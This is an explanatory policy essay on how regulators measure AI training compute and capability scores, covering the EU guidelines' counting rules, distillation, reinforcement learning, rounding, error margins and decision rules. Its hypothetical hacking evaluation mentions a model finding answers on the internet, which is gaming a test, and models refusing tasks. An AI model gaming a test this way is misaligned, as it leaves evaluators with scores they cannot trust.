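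The Commission lists computation that providers "need not" include, so its exceptions are optional and its rules set a minimum for what must be counted. A provider could report either 1.06 × 10^25 or 4.33 × 10^25 for the example model and still follow the guidelines. Two providers that did identical work could therefore file figures that differ fourfold, and anyone comparing the filings would have to check what each had included.

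The Commission also uses two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a provider counts the cumulative total. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This narrower definition applies to the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains a language model with 8 × 10^22 FLOP and spends another 4 × 10^22 generating private training text. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23, but only the first 8 × 10^22 counts towards the threshold, so the model does not meet the criterion. The American state laws have a single definition, which mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data or teacher models.

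### Discarded text and failed experiments

In the Commission's example of its rule on discarded data, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. Erben and colleagues argue that one developer may keep one sample in ten and another one in a hundred, so the same text could have taken very different amounts of compute to produce. This makes it hard for outsiders to estimate the compute behind a dataset. A developer that generated its own data can read the total from its logs, including the compute used for samples it discarded.

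Two of the Commission's exceptions weaken the rule. One is that providers need not count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. This exception makes more sense for text that a provider collected from the internet than for text it generated itself and then published, but it applies regardless of who generated the data or when it became public. If the example model's developer put all of its synthetic text online, it could argue that the model's total had fallen from 1.06 × 10^25 to 9.12 × 10^24, even though the model had not changed.

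Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, partly because records of their origin are often poor and partly because anyone can use them. But they suggest that regulators still count resources that the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the model, so that it cannot release a half-finished model and exclude the compute used to train it.

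The other exception is for failed experiments. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it, and its example is experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded". So the compute used to generate a rejected sample counts if the provider kept anything from the same batch, but not if the whole batch was a failed experiment. The provider decides which batches were failed experiments. The example model's developer used 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP to generate text that it discarded. If it classed half of that compute as failed experiments, the model's total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

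The Forum leaves out experiments in general on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include information from abandoned versions. Erben and colleagues compare such experiments to published research, which nobody adds to a total even though it helps every later model. Casper and colleagues reply that excluding experiments lets a developer hide much of a project, although they concede that no company can cleanly assign its basic research to one model. This is a serious problem for a legal threshold, because if a technique from one experiment goes into five models, somebody has to decide whether to count the experiment once, five times or as a fifth for each model.

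### The growing share of reinforcement learning

All four sets of rules count training done after pre-training, though it added little to the total when governments chose their thresholds. In an article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI puts pre-training at 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training.

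The share was much larger for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems step by step. Erben and colleagues say that about 20 percent of its compute budget went to training after pre-training. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning for a related version, R1-Zero, took one fifth as much compute as pre-training, which would be about 17 percent of the two combined. Such estimates are possible because DeepSeek shared detailed information about its training, which Erben and colleagues say no other developer of reasoning models had done. They also admit that a year earlier they would not have expected so large a shift.

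Epoch AI also estimates that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. It estimates that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. Growth that fast cannot last long. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every five months, it matches pre-training after five months, and another five months of growth would require ten times as many chips. Even if growth stopped when the two were equal, the example model's total would rise to 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP before its developer added any synthetic data, and an estimate that covered only pre-training would miss half of that.

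Developers also have to decide which parts of reinforcement learning to count. Generating the model's attempts takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training on them takes six. If the developer trains once on every token, generation makes up a quarter of the total. Its share can be much higher when the developer searches through many possibilities and trains on few of them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the training would have included about one five-hundredth of the computation.

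Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to generate the moves, because the moves depended on the program's current state and would have been of little use for training another program. The Commission's cumulative definition seems to include this computation too. Its narrower definition is less clear, because a provider could argue that generating an attempt contributes only indirectly to a parameter update.

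The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train reward models. These models score attempts during reinforcement learning, and their quality limits what the main model can learn. Epoch AI notes that developers may generate millions of answers to train them. It also reports that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. As more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, this exception becomes more useful to a developer near the threshold.

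### The dispute over distillation

Of the computations that might count towards the total, training the teacher model is by far the largest. Casper and colleagues regard its exclusion as the most important gap in existing rules, because a developer can put most of its compute into a teacher and then use little to train a capable student. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, although V3 learned partly from R1's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute.

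Casper and colleagues cited the Commission as agreeing with them on this point, based on its draft guidelines from spring 2025. But the final version, from July, lets providers leave out the computation used to train a parent model, even if the parent and student are the same model.

The main objections to counting a teacher model's training compute are practical. Many developers use other companies' models, whose training compute is secret. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a training dataset whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed. They also see no way to work out how much of a teacher's training passed into the text it generated, or to convert an improvement in the student's ability into a number of operations. Human-written text adds no compute to the total, but a developer may not be able to tell whether a dataset it bought contains machine-written text.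 A rule that counted synthetic data only when the developer made it would also favour companies that buy it.

These objections are strong when the teacher belongs to someone else, but weaker when it is the developer's own, because the developer has records of its training compute. For outside models, Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates based on context and market prices. But Epoch AI's ranges for leading models show that an estimate of a rival's secret training run can be off by a factor of several.

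Counting all of a teacher's compute towards its student's total creates a different error. DistilBERT's total would then be 103 percent of its teacher's, although it performed slightly worse. A developer that trained ten students with one teacher would count the teacher's compute ten times. If compute is supposed to indicate ability, the right figure lies between the student's own training compute and the sum of both, but nobody has established what fraction of the teacher's compute to include.

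The gap narrows if developers count the compute used to run the teacher. In the strict form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, so the teacher must also process the training text. Suppose the developer trained the teacher on 22 trillion tokens and then ran it once over the student's 22 trillion. A forward pass takes a third as many operations as training, so this would use 10^25 FLOP, which equals the European threshold. Erben and colleagues count this compute. The Commission exempts only the parent's training, so its general rule appears to cover the compute used to run the parent as well. The gap stays wide when the teacher generates a small amount of very good text, as Epoch AI's account of Microsoft's phi-4 suggests. Generating synthetic data for phi-4 took about 25 percent of its pre-training compute, which Epoch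 AI calls an extreme case. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, GPT-4o.

The exclusion also does less harm if the teacher is itself regulated. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the example model's teacher is above the European threshold, so its developer would have to assess the teacher's risks if it placed the teacher on the EU market. A developer that keeps its teacher in-house may avoid this. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends "placing on the market" to models used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Training a student for sale could arguably be such a process, but the FAQ does not mention teachers.

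### Combined models

Developers can also build a model from existing ones, for example by averaging their parameters. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with another 10^24 each, and then averages them. Erben and colleagues count the shared base once, which gives 1.1 × 10^25. Adding the full totals for the three versions would count the base three times and give 2.7 × 10^25. The Commission includes the training compute behind all the combined weights but doesn't say how to treat a shared base, though counting the same operations more than once would be hard to defend.

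When a developer assembles a mixture of experts from separately trained models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the training compute of the model that used the most, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, rather than the 9 × 10^25 FLOP that the Commission's rule gives. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could use their rule to hide compute. They saw no evidence of this and suggest that regulators change the rule if such evidence appears.

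The Forum counts the compute of several models towards one total only if a developer combines them and trains the result further. A chatbot that merely passes its answers through a separate safety filter is therefore counted as a separate model from the filter. The Forum also proposes that a developer with several versions of the same base model above a threshold report only the best one every six months. This saves repetitive work, but it lets the developer decide which version is best.

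### Should safety work be exempt?

Casper and colleagues want developers to exclude compute used for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data, testing for national security dangers, or training a model to refuse criminal requests. They argue that counting it would give a developer just below a threshold a reason to do less of this work. The Commission lets providers leave out evaluations and red-teaming, but it counts any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, whatever its purpose.

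Erben and colleagues advise against exempting computation based on its purpose. Training that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, and they doubt anyone could consistently separate the two. Casper and colleagues recognise the risk of "safetywashing", presenting ordinary improvements as safety work, and would require a justification that an auditor can check.

Safety training has usually taken little compute. If all the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 on example answers took about 1 percent of its pre-training compute, the part that taught it to refuse requests must have taken less. Exempting so little compute would rarely decide whether a model crosses a threshold, and counting it would rarely discourage developers from doing safety training. An exemption could matter more with reinforcement learning. If the Commission exempted safety training, the example model's developer could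 label slightly more than half of its reinforcement learning as safety work and bring its total below 10^25. That label would be hard to disprove, because a single stage of training may reward a model both for solving problems and for refusing harmful requests. The Commission's distinction between testing and training is easier to apply and removes most of the incentive to mislabel work.

### What a better count would still miss

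Even a complete count of operations gives each one equal weight, but Epoch AI argues that some improve a model more than others. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 percent for GPT-4o to 77 percent for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of hard competition maths problems. Epoch AI thinks the additional training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training. The comparison is imperfect because o1 also spends more time on each answer and OpenAI has not confirmed how the models are related. R1-Zero's training is better documented, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement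 learning.

Some of a product's ability involves no training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes an existing model much better at programming by giving it access to tools. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI would keep compute as a first filter alongside tests of what models can do, but it also recommends research into better measures. Google DeepMind staff co-wrote the article, and the company has an interest in how governments regulate models, though the examples come largely from public results.

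Casper and colleagues suggest adding a separate threshold for development cost. A developer can avoid the large amount of compute needed to generate synthetic text by paying people to write text instead, which costs more. If the example model's developer had replaced its synthetic data this way, the model's total under the Commission's rules would have been 9.12 × 10^24 FLOP, and only a cost threshold could have captured the difference. Erben and colleagues consider such thresholds feasible but see little benefit in them. They estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, a figure that falls as chips improve. They also point out that nobody has settled whether the cost of a model should include salaries and experiments, so a cost threshold would need its own rules on what to count.

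## What do rounding and error margins do to a value near the line?

Once a developer has decided what to count, it has to compare its total with the threshold, which in the EU means checking whether the total is "greater than" 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission requires a provider that notifies it to report the figure to two significant figures, as in 2.3 × 10^25. Under the Commission's rules, the estimate must also be, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The example model's total under the Commission's counting rules, 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, is close enough to the threshold for either rule to matter.

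### Rounding before or after the comparison

To two significant figures, the values around the threshold are 9.8 × 10^24, 9.9 × 10^24, 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25. If a provider rounds its estimate before comparing it with the threshold, the result is greater than 10^25 only if it is at least 1.1 × 10^25. The effective threshold, meaning the lowest unrounded value that is recorded as above 10^25, is therefore 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP if the provider rounds to the nearest value and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if it cuts off the extra digits.

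| Procedure | Effective threshold (FLOP) | Figure compared for the example model | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the unrounded estimate | Just over 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Round up, then compare | Just over 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Round to nearest, then compare | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Cut off digits, then compare | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Round to one significant figure, then compare | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | No |

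The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* most naturally means that providers should compare their compute estimate with the threshold before rounding it. It tells providers to notify the Commission if "the estimated value" meets the threshold, and mentions two significant figures only when listing what the notification should contain. However, neither the passage on notification nor the annex on estimating compute states the order explicitly, and the Commission's FAQ doesn't mention rounding. The guidelines also offer separate technical guidance for EU SEND, the online platform through which providers submit notifications, and one sentence there would be enough to settle the order.

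If providers compare their estimates with the threshold before rounding, one with an estimate of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission but then reports 1.0 × 10^25, which is not greater than 10^25. The notification is supposed to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement, but its main figure indicates that the model does not. If the provider also contests the classification, the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which is zero based on the reported figure.

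Because the law uses "greater than", rounding an estimate before comparing it with the threshold can exempt a model from the rules but never subject one to them. An estimate of 9.96 × 10^24, for example, rounds up to 1.0 × 10^25, which equals the threshold but doesn't exceed it. If the law used "at least", rounding to the nearest value would lower the effective threshold to 9.95 × 10^24. The guidelines may cause some confusion because they repeatedly refer to a value that "meets" the threshold, which in ordinary English includes a value equal to it.

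Rounding shifts a threshold by the largest percentage when the threshold is a power of ten. With two significant figures, the step from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 is 1 percent, but the next step, to 1.1 × 10^25, is 10 percent. Rounding to the nearest value would move a threshold of 10^25 by 5 percent, compared with about half a percent for a threshold of 9 × 10^24. The American threshold of 10^26 is also a power of ten, so a developer that rounded its total to two figures before comparing would shift it by the same 5 percent, or by 10 percent if it rounded down.

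### How rounding loosened the American ozone standard

Regulators faced this problem in 1997, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited ozone in outdoor air to 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. To check whether an area complied, officials averaged the fourth-highest daily value from each of three years. Under an appendix to the rule, they had to round this average to two decimal places, because the standard had two. An average of 0.084 became 0.08 and met the standard. The lowest failing average was 0.085, 6 percent above the limit in the rule.

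The EPA's scientific advisers pointed out that monitors could measure ozone accurately to the third decimal place. In 2008, the agency lowered the standard from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million, a 6 percent reduction, and told officials to keep three decimals and drop the rest. An average of 0.0759 still passed, but the gap between the written limit and the effective one shrank to about 1 percent. The highest three-decimal value that passed fell from 0.084 to 0.075, an 11 percent reduction.

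The ozone convention was lenient, but the EPA had published it in advance and it applied to every area equally, so anyone could work out the effective threshold. A provider that doesn't take the natural reading of the European guidelines can choose its own convention, so two providers with identical models at 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP could reach opposite conclusions about whether their models exceed the threshold.

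Another difference is that ozone monitors were more precise than the rounding rule, while compute estimates are often uncertain by far more than 5 percent. Rounding still matters despite this uncertainty, because doing it before the comparison can only help a model stay below the line, while estimation errors can push a figure either way. Looking at more models does not remove the shift from rounding.

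### The rounding in the Commission's own examples

The Commission ends its guidelines with worked examples for eight unnamed models, to explain its formulas and justify the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. The table shows the results recalculated from the stated inputs, in units of 10^23 FLOP. The inputs come from a copy of the July 2025 text published by the trade news site PPC Land.

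| Model | Inputs multiplied out | Value listed | Rounded to nearest | Digits cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.752 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.08 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.296 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.663 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| E | 3.672 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| F | 1.80 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| G | 1.56 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| H | 6.587 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The values for C and E match rounding to the nearest figure, and those for D, G and H match cutting off digits. For A and F, both methods give the same result. Model B's value, listed to one significant figure, exactly equals the 10^23 threshold. If any digit in this copy differs from the official files on the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the official files take precedence.

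The examples show how easily rounding conventions get mixed, even in a short list by an author with nothing to gain. They don't establish a motive, since the Commission doesn't train models and only model B is close enough to the threshold for the rounding to matter. At least one discrepancy also has an innocent alternative explanation. The summary list gives model D 1.5 billion parameters, while the calculation uses 1.54 billion. With 1.5 billion, the result is 1.62, which correctly rounds to 1.6. An inspector who found the same mixture in a developer's records couldn't treat it as evidence of manipulation.

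### Rounding along the way

Model B's calculation also rounds an input. It assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion. With the rated speed, the result is 1.12 × 10^23. A rule on how to round the final figure can't correct this, because the precision is lost in the inputs.

Small reductions in several inputs compound because the chip formula multiplies them. Suppose the example model's developer rounds each input down to two significant figures, so that 8,192 chips become 8,100, 28.3 days become 28, and 989 trillion FLOP per second become 980 trillion. Its estimate falls by 3 percent, from 7.92 × 10^24 to 7.68 × 10^24 FLOP, even without rounding the result.

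Rounding can cause a larger error when the total is a sum of rounded entries. If the developer records compute in whole units of 10^24 FLOP and drops the fractions, 7.92 for pre-training, 1.2 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 for synthetic data become 7, 1 and 1. The total is then 9 × 10^24, which puts the model below the threshold. Rounding each entry to the nearest unit gives 8, 1 and 2, a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Two significant figures per entry would give 1.06 × 10^25, which is nearly exact. The error comes from using one coarse unit for entries of very different sizes, and it gets worse as the number of entries grows.

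### What the 30 percent margin allows

The European Commission says it allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult to make, for example before training is complete. The margin is 30% of the reported figure, not the true one, so for a reported value R, the true value should lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. A report of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore compatible with any true value from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

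A model is certain to be below the threshold only if 1.3R is no more than 10^25, which requires a reported value R under about 7.7 × 10^24. It is certain to be above the threshold only if 0.7R exceeds 10^25, which requires R to be more than about 1.43 × 10^25. A reported value between these two figures doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on, even if the provider followed the rule perfectly.

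The rule is stricter on low estimates than on high ones because the 30 percent margin is calculated from the reported figure. If the true value is T, the lowest acceptable report is T ÷ 1.3, which is 23 percent too low, and the highest is T ÷ 0.7, which is 43 percent too high. For the example model, any report from 8.2 × 10^24 to 1.52 × 10^25 would be acceptable. If the Commission had instead allowed an error of 30 percent of the true value, a provider could have reported 10^25 for a model that used 1.43 × 10^25.

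The same wording limits how far rounding and estimation errors can add up. The Commission refers to an "overall" margin around the "reported" estimate, so any difference between a provider's calculation and the rounded figure in its notification counts toward the 30 percent. A provider can't round 1.09 × 10^25 down to 1.0 × 10^25 and then claim a margin of 30 percent above 1.09 × 10^25.

How far a provider can deliberately understate its compute within the margin depends on the meaning of "best judgement". Suppose a provider thinks its model took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and records 9.9 × 10^24. Read literally, the rule permits this, since the provider believes the recorded figure is accurate to within 30 percent. On this reading, every provider could understate its compute by the full margin, and the effective threshold is 1.3 × 10^25. The better reading is that an estimate is the value the provider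 thinks most likely, and that the margin covers errors the provider doesn't know about. The stated reason for the margin supports this, as does the duty to document the assumptions, method and uncertainties behind the estimate. A provider's lawyers could still argue for the literal reading, but the Commission could rule it out by asking for the most likely value.

The rule also doesn't specify how often the true value must fall within the margin. A 30 percent margin might contain the true value always, 95 percent of the time, or two-thirds of the time. If errors follow a normal distribution, a margin that holds 95 percent of the time corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 percent, and one that holds two-thirds of the time corresponds to about 30 percent, twice as large.

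When a company modifies someone else's model, the error margin applies to both figures in the one-third test, because both are estimates. If the recorded ratio is exactly one third and each figure is within its margin, the true ratio can be anywhere from 18 to 62 percent.

### Choosing among several estimates

A margin describes how far one estimate may be off, but it doesn't restrict how many estimates a provider makes. Suppose a model's true total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and estimates are correct on average with a standard deviation of 15 percent, or 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate falls at or below 10^25 FLOP if it is too low by at least 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.61 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens 27 percent of the time.

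The lower of two independent estimates is above the threshold only if both are. The chance of that is 0.73 × 0.73, or 53 percent, so the lower estimate is at or below the threshold 47 percent of the time. The lowest of three is at or below it 61 percent of the time. The table adds the effect of rounding to two significant figures before the comparison.

| Estimates made, lowest one recorded | Compared unrounded | Rounded to nearest first | Digits cut off first |
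|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Two | 47% | 62% | 75% |
| Three | 61% | 76% | 88% |

The chance that a model 10 percent over the threshold is reported as under it ranges from about one in four to almost nine in ten, even with good-faith estimates and common rounding conventions.

This can happen without anyone intending to pick the lowest number. An engineer has more reason to recheck an estimate above the threshold than one below it, because a result above the threshold will cost the company money. Suppose the engineer makes a second estimate only when the first is above the threshold, and then records the second. The chance of recording a value at or below the threshold is 27 percent from the first estimate plus 27 percent of the remaining 73 percent, or about 47 percent in total. That is the same chance as if the engineer had always made two estimates and recorded the lower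 one.

The same two estimates would make the record more reliable if the engineer always made both and recorded their average. The standard deviation would fall to 10.6 percent, and the chance of a figure at or below the threshold would fall to 20 percent. Averaging three estimates would reduce that chance to 15 percent.

These figures assume independent errors, which is often too pessimistic because two estimates of the same run usually share inputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the lower estimate falls at or below the threshold 41 percent of the time instead of 47. But the errors could also be larger than assumed. With a standard deviation of 30 percent, even a single estimate has a 38 percent chance of falling at or below the threshold.

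Choosing the lowest of several estimates quickly becomes less useful as a model's true training compute rises above the threshold. At a true value of 1.3 × 10^25, a single estimate falls at or below the threshold 6 percent of the time, and the lowest of three does so 17 percent of the time. At 1.5 × 10^25, the figures are 1 and 4 percent. A developer whose model used twice the threshold will almost never get an honest estimate at or below it, however many estimates it makes, so it would have to change what it counts to get the model under the threshold.

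### Who bears the doubt

Engineers who test whether products meet a specification routinely use decision rules, which state how to account for uncertainty when comparing a measurement with a limit. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a group of international measurement and standards bodies, set out the theory in *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (2012), known as JCGM 106. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, an association of bodies that accredit testing laboratories, published practical advice in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), known as ILAC-G8.

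The simplest rule, which JCGM 106 calls simple acceptance, is to accept an item if its measured value is within the limit, regardless of the uncertainty. Producer and customer share the risk, because a faulty item may pass and a good one may fail. For a measurement right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can approach 50 percent. To keep the risk tolerable, customers usually also set a maximum for the uncertainty.

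A stricter rule sets the acceptance limit inside the legal limit, and the distance between them is called the guard band. An item passes only if its measured value is within the legal limit by at least the guard band, so measurement uncertainty counts against the producer. A common choice in ILAC-G8 is a guard band equal to the 95 percent uncertainty of the measurement, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing an item below 2.5 percent.

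A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit, so that a reading slightly over the limit does not count as a violation. JCGM 106 gives the example of police using a radar gun whose standard uncertainty is 2 percent. To be 99.9 percent sure that a driver exceeded a speed limit of 100 km/h, they would issue a ticket only for a reading of about 107 km/h or more.

The following table applies the rules to the European threshold, using a 30 percent error margin that holds 95 times in 100. The last two columns show how often a single estimate would lead to the wrong answer for a model slightly above the threshold and for one slightly below it.

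| Decision rule | Treat the model as above the threshold if the estimate exceeds | Model at 1.1 × 10^25 escapes | Model at 9 × 10^24 gets caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard band below the line, provider bears the doubt | 7.7 × 10^24 | 2% | 83% |
| Simple acceptance, both share it | 10^25 | 27% | 23% |
| Guard band above the line, authority bears the doubt | 1.43 × 10^25 | 98% | Almost never |

The European rules most resemble simple acceptance, because the European Commission has providers compare their estimate directly with the threshold and caps the uncertainty at 30 percent. But the Commission never specifies a decision rule, and other wording in its guidelines suggests a different one. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. Erben and colleagues discuss "reasonable certainty"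 about crossing the threshold and think it needs further clarification.

Being reasonably likely to cross a threshold is different from being reasonably certain to. The guidelines give no percentages, but suppose that "reasonably likely" means a chance of at least 25 percent and "reasonable certainty" means 95 percent. With a standard deviation of 15 percent, a provider would have to notify at an estimate of 9.1 × 10^24 under the first standard and 1.33 × 10^25 under the second. A provider and an official could both read the same file sensibly and still disagree about whether notification was required for any model between those two figures.

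### What a strict guard band would cost

There is a good argument for making providers bear the uncertainty, since they hold the logs, choose the method, and can reduce the uncertainty by measuring better. Under simple acceptance, a developer slightly over the threshold benefits from measuring badly. If the standard deviation is 5 percent, a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has only a 3 percent chance of being measured below the threshold. That chance rises to 27 percent with a standard deviation of 15 percent, and to 38 percent with a standard deviation of 30 percent. A guard band based on the developer's documented uncertainty reverses this incentive. If the developer can show that its estimate is good to within 10 percent, the acceptance limit rises from 7.7 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24.

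The drawback is that models whose true compute is below the threshold would often be caught too. This would happen 83 percent of the time for a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 60 percent for one at 8 × 10^24. Their developers would then face the duties for systemic risk, at least until the Commission accepted an objection.

A strict guard band would have made little difference to the largest developers. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, training compute rises from 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 in about two months, so the leading models would have come under the rules only that much earlier. Smaller developers may stay in that range for years, and the law was written not to cover them.

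A guard band also raises a legal difficulty. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but not through its non-binding guidelines. If the guidelines introduced a guard band, a provider with an estimate of 8 × 10^24 could fairly object that the Commission was applying a threshold that had not been enacted.

ILAC-G8 describes a compromise in which results near the limit get their own label, such as "conditional pass" or "conditional fail". In the European case, estimates between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 would get one of these labels. The provider could then have to show its calculation or improve the estimate before anyone decided which duties apply. A developer truly below the threshold would have to do some paperwork, but would also have a reason to measure carefully.

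How strict the rule should be depends partly on whether crossing the threshold does sudden harm. A guard band makes most sense when it does, as with the load on a crane. But a model just over the 10^25 FLOP threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25, is probably not much more dangerous than one just under it, at 9 × 10^24, so missing the first is about as bad as catching the second. That favours simple acceptance, provided the estimates are right on average.

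Guard bands deal poorly with biased estimates because they apply equally to unbiased ones. An acceptance limit of 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP would compensate for the 13 percent bias that comes from recording the lowest of three estimates, but it would also apply to a developer that made one estimate and recorded it. If that developer's model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, its chance of being wrongly treated as over the threshold would rise from 23 to 58 percent.

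## How much can scoring conventions move an evaluation result?

Rounding and estimation errors can change a compute figure by tens of percent. A test score can change much more, because it depends on how the tester ran and graded the test as well as on the model. Capability thresholds rely on these scores, but testers have few settled rules for producing them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The comment period closed in March 2026.

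### From fifty tasks to one percentage

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability on 50 tasks. In each one, the model has to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of text. The developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards at a score of 50 percent. The model gets one attempt per task, and the grading software records 23 successes, a score of 46 percent.

The logs show that in 3 of the 23 successes, the model found the answer on the internet. In 3 of the 27 failures, the model refused to try, and in 2 more the test software crashed. The table shows the scores the developer could report for the same model, depending on how it counts these cases.

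| Choice | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Report the software's count | 23 of 50 | 46% |
| Drop ten easy tasks, nine of which the model solved | 14 of 40 | 35% |
| Drop ten hard tasks, none of which it solved | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| Count cheating as failure | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Leave out refusals and crashes | 23 of 45 | 51% |
| Repeat refusals and crashes, with three successes | 26 of 50 | 52% |
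| Average the scores for three types of task | (60 + 27 + 20) ÷ 3 | 36% |
| Report the type with the highest score | 18 of 30 | 60% |

The developer could defend each of these. It might drop easy tasks because every recent model solves them, or hard ones because it suspects they are faulty. Researchers also drop tasks to save money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used at most 100 tasks from each of five public benchmarks, or standard test sets. It used only 12 from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and removed the multiple-choice questions from another benchmark. The researchers warn that readers can't compare their scores directly with published ones.

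The need for automatic grading also affects which tasks a test includes. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, caution that automation favours abilities a machine can easily score over those the tester wants to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design evaluations for one new task, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. A test made up only of coding problems would not have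 revealed that weakness.

Software can check whether a model found a hidden text, but longer answers often need a human or another language model as judge. The International Network advises testers to compare an automatic judge with human graders on a sample of answers. Testers must also decide whether to give partial credit. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack in 32 steps. A model that completes 16 of them scores 50 percent with partial credit and zero if only a complete attack counts.

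How to score refusals depends on what the developer wants to know. A refusal is a failure if the question is whether the released product helps attackers. If the question is what the model could do with its safeguards disabled, a refusal leaves it unanswered, and counting it as a failure makes the score too low. The International Network tells testers to record whether safeguards were on, but knows of no reliable way to prevent unintended refusals. Crashes aren't evidence of what the model can or can't do. McFadyen and colleagues re-ran every attempt in which a single response took longer than 90 minutes. This rule is fair because it applies to all models, whatever the result. Repeating crashed runs only when the score looked low, or only when it looked high, would introduce bias.

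In the table, the model solved 18 of 30 tasks about websites, 4 of 15 about encryption and 1 of 5 about analysing compiled programs. Averaging over tasks gives websites the most weight, while averaging over types weights the three types equally. Neither average is obviously right for a safety threshold, because an attacker can choose the kind of attack the model is best at. The International Network likewise distinguishes average accuracy, which suits typical performance, from worst-case statistics, which suit risk assessment.

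Rounding matters less for scores than for compute, because a score out of 50 moves in steps of two percentage points. But a score can equal the threshold exactly, and the result then depends on whether the framework defines the threshold as "at least 50 percent" or "more than 50 percent". A model with a 50 percent chance of solving each task solves exactly 25 of 50 about 11 percent of the time.

### How many attempts?

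A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so testers often let it try each task several times. A common measure is pass@k, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because the model fails a task only if all k attempts fail. For a model with a 20 percent chance per attempt on every task, the scoring rule gives almost any result:

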